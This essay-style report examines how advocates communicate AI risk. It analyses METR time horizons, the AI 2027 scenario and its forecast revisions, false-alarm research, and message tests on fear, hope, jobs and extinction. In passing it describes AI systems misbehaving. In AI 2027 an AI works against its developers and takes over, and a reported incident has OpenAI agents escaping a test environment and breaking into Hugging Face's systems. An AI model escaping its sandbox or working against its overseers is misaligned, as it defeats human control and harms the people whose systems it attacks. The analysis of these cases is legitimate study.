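Critics have also criticized the measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the tasks were contrived and that the human completion times came from a very small, unrepresentative group of people. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that progress in 2025 was on tasks that take people between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. METR has since added harder tasks, so the objection about the number of tasks applies mainly to the older chart.

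A newer problem is that equal rises on a time-horizon chart can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that longer tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate. They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. Part of the early growth may have required little improvement in the AI systems.

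At least one of the errors makes AI look less capable than it is. METR timed only the people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's January note still supports the rate of growth, so an advocate can defend saying that the length of software task AI can handle has been doubling every few months. The claim that "AI can now do a 27-hour job" is much easier to attack.

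Sceptics also cite METR. In its 2025 randomised trial, developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now sped people up by about 20%. Sceptics are still likely to bring up the first trial when someone presents METR as an authority.

### The story told by *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In 2027 the systems take over the coding and then the rest of the work, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. Staff find evidence that one system, Agent-4, has been working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on to stay ahead of China,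 and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer successor.

The scenario quickly found a large audience. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that within weeks almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The group also appeared on programmes as different as the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's show. A video retelling by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours later drew millions of views. These figures measure only attention, and nobody seems to have published a study of whether audiences changed their minds, or whether they remembered the automated research or only the ending.

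The authors didn't expect AI to become a public priority soon. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem, even though AI systems would by then be able to hack on their own. They noted that climate change, which many people worry about, had recently scored 1%.

The date in the title of AI 2027 has caused the most trouble. When the scenario came out, none of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast. It was closer to the single most likely year, which can differ a lot from the median. The AI Futures Project explained the difference using shocks that might delay AI. A market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest might each have a 30% chance of happening, which is low enough to leave each one out of the story. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%, so the story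 describes a smoother path than the authors expect.

Few readers keep that distinction in mind. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model around the end of 2025, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained of substantial errors in this and similar articles, which had compared the old most likely year with a new median. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the coverage implied. The group also conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

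In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, however, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward the date when they expected AI to take over coding. They defined this as the point where a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the date slightly earlier again. They also said that relying on METR's chart had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

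The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around January 2026 | AI takes over coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
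| April 2026 | AI takes over coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI takes over AI research | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder to reach than the others, and Lifland and colleagues now expect it sooner. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report was under 4%. They deserve credit for publishing that number. But an outsider who sees a forecast move by years within months may reasonably conclude that nobody can forecast this well.

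In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, but the best score on one well-known coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted that a graph they had shared of future time horizons contained an error. Progress matched the pace their model actually implied, but was only about two-thirds as fast as the graph showed.

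By November, people on both sides could cite new data. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic as much as it does five months later in the scenario *AI 2027*. Eleven days afterwards, Naam wrote that the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times those seen inside OpenAI and Google. Both can be true, since the first claim concerns the pace of research at one company and the second concerns the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably, but that is not a satisfying answer for someone who asks whether the scenario is coming true.

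### Why a detailed story is easier to believe

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because relations are suspended in both. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

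In this example of the conjunction effect, the invasion gives people a reason for the break in relations. That makes the two events together easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign that they are more likely. A scenario like *AI 2027* works the same way. "AI gets out of control" is vague, but a reader can follow a story in which a company under pressure from a Chinese rival ignores evidence about Agent-4.

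A scenario with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 33% chance of coming true in full, because the probabilities multiply. A reader who found each step plausible may think the whole scenario is 80% likely.

That calculation underestimates the probability of a well-built scenario, because the steps usually depend on each other. If AI takes over coding, it becomes more likely to take over the rest of research. If the first step has a probability of 80%, and each of the next four has a probability of 95% given the ones before, the whole scenario has a probability of about 65%. A critic who shows that a detailed story is improbable has also shown little about how likely its ending is, because the ending could come about in many other ways. AI might get out of control even if China never steals anything from OpenBrain.

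On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended writing a scenario by saying that he and his co-authors knew of no good ones that tried to play events all the way through. A general warning can leave out awkward parts, such as what the government does when it finds out, but someone writing a scenario has to decide what happens. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that they deliberately filled theirs with predictions that could turn out false, so that they could check them later.

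The responses in 2025 support this defence. Critics picked out particular steps, and the authors could answer them. The software engineer Steve Newman noted that the authors expected superintelligence to take about a hundred years without help from AI, and about one year with it. He argued that this would require almost every part of research to speed up enormously, and that a single bottleneck would make the forecast wrong. Others wrote rival scenarios in which a crash or a war delayed everything. Most vague warnings don't get a debate this good, though the people taking part already followed AI closely.

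Newcomers have trouble telling illustration from forecast in a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer conjunction errors when they thought in terms of cases, such as how many people out of a hundred fit a description. An advocate could likewise say, "If we could run the next ten years a hundred times, I think something like this would happen in about twenty." Nobody seems to have tested this approach with a story about AI.

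### What a missed date costs

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. If 2027 passes without the rapid progress described in the scenario "AI 2027" too, people may stop listening to warnings. Weather forecasters also worry that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, and researchers have studied this problem for decades.

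The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with more and fewer false warnings between 1986 and 2004. Where false alarms were more common, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This suggests that people who have sat through several false alarms are slower to take shelter, although Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties, not on how people responded to warnings.

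Other researchers have found that false alarms matter less. After two hurricanes threatened the Carolina coast in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an earlier false alarm played little part in residents' decisions about whether to leave. In a 2015 study of tornado warnings, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people disagree about what a false alarm is, and that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict what its residents believed the rate to be. But residents of counties with higher actual rates were less likely to take protective action. Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings in those years were false. So false alarms do seem to make people less likely to act, but the effect varies with the hazard, and people tolerate many of them.

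Tornado warnings have advantages that AI warnings lack. They come from one agency, obeying them takes an hour in the basement, and people have seen pictures of the damage when a warning is right. A person who hears about AI from a dozen advocates with different dates may remember only that "they" were wrong. Nobody can build a record of correct extinction warnings, so advocates can earn credibility only from smaller, earlier predictions, such as those about revenue and test scores in *AI 2027*.

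When a predicted event doesn't happen by the stated date, how much credibility the advocate should lose depends on how confident they were. In a made-up case, a listener thinks an advocate is equally likely to understand AI or to be guessing. If the advocate understands AI, the chance that the event happens by the stated date is whatever the advocate said it was. If the advocate is guessing, the chance is 5%. The date then passes without the event.

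| Chance the advocate gave | Listener's belief that the advocate understands AI, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 46% |

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, an advocate who was nearly certain of it loses almost all credibility, while one who gave it a 20% chance loses very little. A 20% chance of disaster is still an excellent reason to act, so a modest forecast weakens the advocate's case less than it might seem to.

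Some evidence suggests that people respond to stated odds in roughly this way. In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using computer advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions. However, the volunteers saw the odds every time, whereas newspaper readers often get only the year.

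Advocates can also miss a predicted date because they succeed in slowing AI down. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, but they call for one in the same post. If companies or governments listen, 2027 may end without AI that can replace human researchers, and much of the public will see that as another false alarm.

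## Fear, hope and everyday harms

Advocates have to decide how frightening to be and which harm to put first. Frightening articles raise people's sense of the danger more than hopeful ones do, but they don't clearly win more support for regulation. When people have to choose between short messages, they find those about jobs and children more motivating than those about extinction. It is much less certain that such messages lead people to act, or to support rules that would help with self-improving AI.

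### Fear and hope

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's views or behaviour by scaring them. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people deal with a threat when they believe they can do something effective about it. Otherwise they try to calm their fear, for instance by deciding that the threat isn't real. A doctor who frightens a smoker can recommend quitting, but somebody who warns about AI has nothing so simple to recommend.

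Johanna Roniger tested warnings about AI that appealed to fear, hope or both for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, probably in the summer of 2023 (she wrote the dissertation over a summer and borrowed questions from polls of that year). Three groups each read a different article she had written, and the fourth, a control group, read none. All three articles said that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

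The fear article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low. But readers also found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support. It was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. Here too, more fear was associated with more support. The hope article frightened readers less, but it seems to have made up for this because they found it more credible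 and were more likely to believe that regulation would work, much as Witte's model predicts.

The fear article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Someone who thinks researchers are solving the problem has less reason to stop them, so campaigners for a halt may need a different tone from campaigners for ordinary regulation. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the risks or discuss them in the next six months.

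Roniger asked readers to treat these results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. The study also used only one article for each tone, so the hope article may have done well for some other reason, such as clearer writing. People reported their emotions after reading, and those who already worried about AI may have reported more fear, so the links between emotions and policy views are weaker evidence than the comparisons between articles.

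Hope that people can deal with the risks is different from optimism about AI itself. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which 1,936 American adults read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence on how AI could improve lives, and others read one on how it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 among those who read about improving lives and 2.41 among those who read about the end of humanity. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence.

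Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures. Images of menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) when these images accompanied the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest (2.70) when pictures of Siri and Alexa accompanied the cheerful sentence. Menacing images may therefore add a little to the effect of a frightening text. The experiment predates ChatGPT, though, and people who now use AI every day may react differently.

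### One victim or millions

Nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, so people who warn about extinction have no real victim to describe, which could be a serious handicap. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, examined the common belief that people will spend more to save a known person than an unknown one.

Tabi Ward looked for a similar effect with AI in an honours thesis, which the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or chemical weapons that AI had helped to design. Each story came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern about AI rose after every story, and it rose more after the versions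 about an individual victim.

The post is inconsistent about why stories about individuals raised more concern. Its text says readers found them more vivid than the statistical versions, but a chart caption says less vivid. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because concern was 0.06 points lower among people who read the statistical versions, and the post's analysis attributes about two-thirds of that gap to those versions being less vivid. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 60, but 0.06 points is tiny on any ordinary rating scale. An advocate who has a good story about an individual should probably use it, but shouldn't expect it to raise concern much.

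The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in the future, since the rest came from news reports. So a danger doesn't have to exist yet to be vivid. But one person's death from a nerve agent is much easier to picture than the steps by which AI might take over AI research and escape human control. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applied to existential risk, because making stories about that risk specific seemed to backfire.

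### Jobs and children against extinction

Some campaigners think the problem is what the warnings are about, and that changing the tone won't fix it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that advocates should begin with harms people already recognise. They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

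The study used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least" votes from its "most" votes and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,400 "most" votes and 700 "least" votes out of 3,500 appearances would score 0.2. The method's advantage over ordinary polls, where people can call everything important, is that it forces them to choose.

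Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people more often picked those on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

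This is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but the scores are only relative. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of people to contact a representative and one about extinction would get 10%. The extinction message would rank lower despite working nearly as well. The ranking could be the same if the figures were 1% and 0%, in which case neither message would be much use.

People also don't always know what persuades them. The sham argument about music in AI Impacts' polls got a high rating but did little to raise readers' estimates of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them act, but did not check whether they did.

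The result for each theme depended on very few messages. One of the three mental health messages described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Clumsy wording could have lowered the result for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

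None of the messages isolated self-improvement, so the test can't show how well a warning about it would work. Short messages also favour familiar harms. People already understand losing a job, but it takes more than a sentence to explain why AI that does AI research might be dangerous. Roniger's articles were long enough for an explanation, and they raised concern about existential risk.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and this is a reason to treat their finding with caution. But Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want to reduce it, so the finding is unwelcome to their own side.

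### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilise people, but acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by clinging to their existing view of the world and rejecting the message. Trippenbach and colleagues think a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then sets off this mortality avoidance.

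Their own results fit this theory poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten the reader's life, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. The theme of children reminded people of death too. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. A defender could answer that the theory concerns only people's own deaths, but that doesn't explain the result for weapons.

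Other evidence also counts against the theory. Roniger's fear article raised readers' estimates of the danger, which would be unlikely if most of them had rejected it, though its lower credibility suggests that some did. The audience in the study by Kestin and Soares also became more worried after an hour on human extinction, but those people had chosen to attend. A group of laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments for a project called Many Labs 4 and could not reproduce the effect.

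Trippenbach and colleagues themselves praise *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for mobilising the public. They say it succeeded because millions of people at the time remembered bombed cities. That may be right, but those viewers were surely thinking about death.

Another of the three explanations is exponential growth bias, which could make *AI 2027* seem unrealistic. It explains the ranking poorly, because a short message about extinction doesn't require readers to project exponential growth.

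The last explanation, the self-reference effect, fits best. People remember and engage with information more easily when they can connect it to their own lives, and few can do that with a superintelligent machine. But people without children also ranked the theme of children second. People may engage more with harms they can easily picture, even if those harms would happen to somebody else.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, then rose in August 2025 along with news of Adam Raine's death. This shows that one terrible story can make people curious about regulation. The data don't rule out that warnings about extinction could do the same, because they stop in September 2025, a year before a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put extinction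 in the headlines.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't expect AI to cause extinction. In The Argument's poll only 27% of voters thought it likely, and someone who doesn't expect a disaster has little reason to sign a petition against it. If disbelief is the problem, better evidence should help advocates, but if people are avoiding the thought of death, a more convincing case that AI could cause extinction could make them avoid it more.

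### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage even when they work, because they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This view is called the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes it, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The disagreement is partly between two research communities, one concerned with AI safety and the other with AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways the two communities deal with each other, from open confrontation to deliberate attempts to find common ground.

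*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. This claim requires both that the talk causes the hype and that the hype leads people to neglect those harms. A simpler account is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction.

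Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

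As intended, the headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares these people's views of present harms with those of the control group.

| View of present harms | Scale | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is capable of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
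| Their impact would be significant | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 supports the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests, and this result narrowly missed significance. The effect also did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The +0.18 is the only figure in the table that was clearly significant after adjustment, and it is in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts.

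This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. A person can rate both dangers nine out of ten in a survey, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on extinction has no time left for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to follow hearings and budgets to settle that.

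The experiments also support the idea that extinction warnings have less effect because people don't believe them. In June, people rated existential risks as clearly less likely than present harms. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, though they probably didn't mean that a catastrophe for humanity matters no more than misinformation or job losses. The headline of the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is therefore true of the likelihood ratings but not of the impact ratings.

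Messages about present harms may displace fears of catastrophe. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies public communication, recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. It then advises adding that AI isn't conscious and giving concrete examples of bias in policing, child welfare and health care. In the institute's tests, people who had said AI might take over seemed reassured when told it isn't conscious, and the conversation turned to preventing harm. The institute counts this as a success, but an advocate worried about loss of control would not, because that danger doesn't depend on consciousness.

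Most of this research was done well before its publication in May 2026. FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before ChatGPT was released. It held focus groups with 36 people in August 2023 and interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. The survey messages were all about understanding AI and its biases, not extinction or the speed of progress, so the guide can't show which subject works better.

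The institute's advice to explain that people are involved at every stage of AI development may also become outdated, because automated AI research is making that explanation less accurate. Two messages on this theme reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by 4% and 6%, but campaigners who have taught people that humans do it all will have to correct that claim.

### From worry about jobs to a petition

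People may call a message motivating and still do nothing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues came closer to measuring action in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing.

The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two. Every participant could then choose one of three real Change.org petitions to sign, which matched the statements, or sign none.

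In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the other groups differed.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The warning about jobs made people want more from politicians but didn't make them more willing to act themselves. More surprisingly, the balanced statement increased demand for action but reduced people's willingness to take part. Perhaps hearing both sides left people less sure which petition to support. The drop after the optimistic statement doesn't contradict Roniger's result for hope, because her hopeful article was about reducing the dangers of AI, while this statement was about its benefits.

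About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so the right-hand column shows intentions to sign. The polling company required them to put the link at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. When they questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy views.

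The statements didn't make people think their own jobs were in greater danger either. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people worry more about what AI will do to society than about their own position. This is another reason to doubt that a message has to be about people's own circumstances.

A warning about jobs might not produce action, and the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest why. Participants cared deeply about employment, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own positions. Children may therefore be the better theme for a campaign, despite ranking second, because people in both parties already expect the government to protect children.

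### The dispute over winning the wrong policies

Some people who worry about self-improving AI object that a campaign about jobs will win support for policies about jobs. Voters who fear unemployment may ask for retraining or a universal income, and a government could provide both while companies kept automating AI research. Breaking up large technology companies, another policy that Battiston and colleagues asked about, could increase the danger if it added competitors to an AI race.

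Trippenbach and colleagues hope that separate complaints about AI will merge into a demand for general rules, as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Officials who learned to enforce those rules would be better prepared for catastrophic risks.

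They admit that this may not happen. A campaign could stall at age limits, parental controls or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability. Opponents could also dismiss it as a moral panic. A comparison of a few possible policies shows that some of the rules they hope for would not cover automated AI research.

| Policy | Harm it mainly addresses | Effect on AI research inside a company |
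| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining or a universal income | Lost jobs | Little or none |
| Age limits on chatbots | Harm to children | None |
| Safety tests before public release | Unsafe products | None, if the company never releases the system |
| Independent audits that include internal systems | Several, including loss of control | Outsiders could see progress speeding up |

The third row is the most important. Many of the researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies to keep their research-capable models in-house. If they do, a law that applies only once a product goes on sale wouldn't reach those models, however strict it was. A campaign about chatbots and children would naturally lead to that kind of law, because the children are using products.

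The evidence for the objection is mixed. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for education policies and redistribution, by similar amounts. Support for some policies depended more on the message. For example, the pessimistic statement produced more support for taxing robots than the optimistic one did. People apparently wanted politicians to do something about AI but had no firm views on what, which leaves room for advocates to suggest a policy.

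Some messages might serve both campaigns. FrameWorks Institute recommends talking about the few powerful companies that control AI, and in its interviews this message led people to suggest regulating the industry and making data more transparent. Concern about unaccountable companies applies both to a biased insurance system and to a laboratory that lets AI run its research. But the interviews were few and the messages were about bias, so nobody knows whether people who heard them would support inspecting a laboratory.

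Advocates who lead with everyday harms also assume they will have time to move on to the larger risk. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to treat each early success as a step towards broader regulation. That could take several elections, and people who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years don't think they have that long. They may do better to ask directly for limits on automated AI research, even though that message is less popular.

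## Who delivers the warning and what they can point to

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can see how fast its research is going, so people who hear a warning about automated AI research mostly have to take somebody's word for it. This makes it important who is speaking and what evidence they can show. In one pair of message tests, a message about a real incident seemed to persuade conservatives after warnings from famous executives had failed. Executives sell the product they are warning about, and critics often treat their warnings as advertising.

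### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm ran on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women took part. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which passages they like.

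Engagious expected a script to work best if it began with harms that people already worried about, used that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turned to regulation. It tested six policies:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
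- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. But the script did not make catastrophe seem plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Partisan dislike of the speakers isn't an obvious explanation, because Musk spent heavily to help elect President Trump in 2024. The argument from expert opinion also came last in AI Impacts' polls, so appeals to authority may be weak in general.

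Before the second round, the public learned the full extent of an incident in which OpenAI agents had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

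Conservatives then accepted regulation grudgingly. They mistrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

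### What the incident can and can't show

In the second script, Engagious replaced the executives with the incident and acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. Conservatives may have warmed to the script because of the incident, the removal of the executives, or the acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction. A better test would randomly assign people to scripts with only the executives, only the incident, both or neither.

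Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores. Focus groups are usually small, so their results can easily mislead. Suppose each round had 40 people, and the share who found catastrophe plausible rose from 40% to 60% from one round to the next. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 14. People in a focus group also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest.

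Engagious doesn't name a client either. It calls its main script "pro-safety" and reports as its most important finding that a compelling case for guardrails exists, so it was apparently looking for a message that works. The opposing script described enormous future gains in health, food production and the economy, and Engagious itself calls those arguments weak. A capable opponent would probably talk about losing to China, which already worried some of the conservative men.

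Still, the result is plausible. The sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks debating AI risk with worried specialists also said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Scientists have also taken the incident seriously. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, cites a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that treats the incident as evidence about the risk of losing human control.

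The incident is much weaker evidence for a warning about speed. It shows that AI agents can get past the limits their developers set, but we can learn little from it about whether AI will take over AI research or how fast progress would then be. The storyline that Engagious recommends includes AI threatening humans on its own, but not AI improving itself. An advocate who uses this storyline may, without mentioning an intelligence explosion, persuade people that loss of control is possible. Listeners may also draw the more modest conclusion that AI companies need better computer security.

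Surprise may also have contributed to the effect. The journalist Derek Thompson says in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's August analysis of the hack went viral, yet most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the incident. Later audiences are more likely to already know the story, and to know that nothing terrible followed.

If people support all six policies without fearing a catastrophe, advocates may not need that fear to win support for them. People can want a say over data centres or tighter controls on chips for other reasons. Fear could still affect how high people rank AI among other issues, but Engagious doesn't report any findings on that.

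### Whether the companies' warnings are advertising

Most industries accused of harm say the evidence is weak. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives the example of experts from Meta and YouTube, who argued this in a recent court case about addictive design. Even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, but AI executives say their tools could one day wipe out civilisation. AlgorithmWatch thinks they do this to draw attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich.

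Some company warnings sound like boasts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Ball meant to warn about loss of control, but an investor could easily read the essay as a description of a valuable product.

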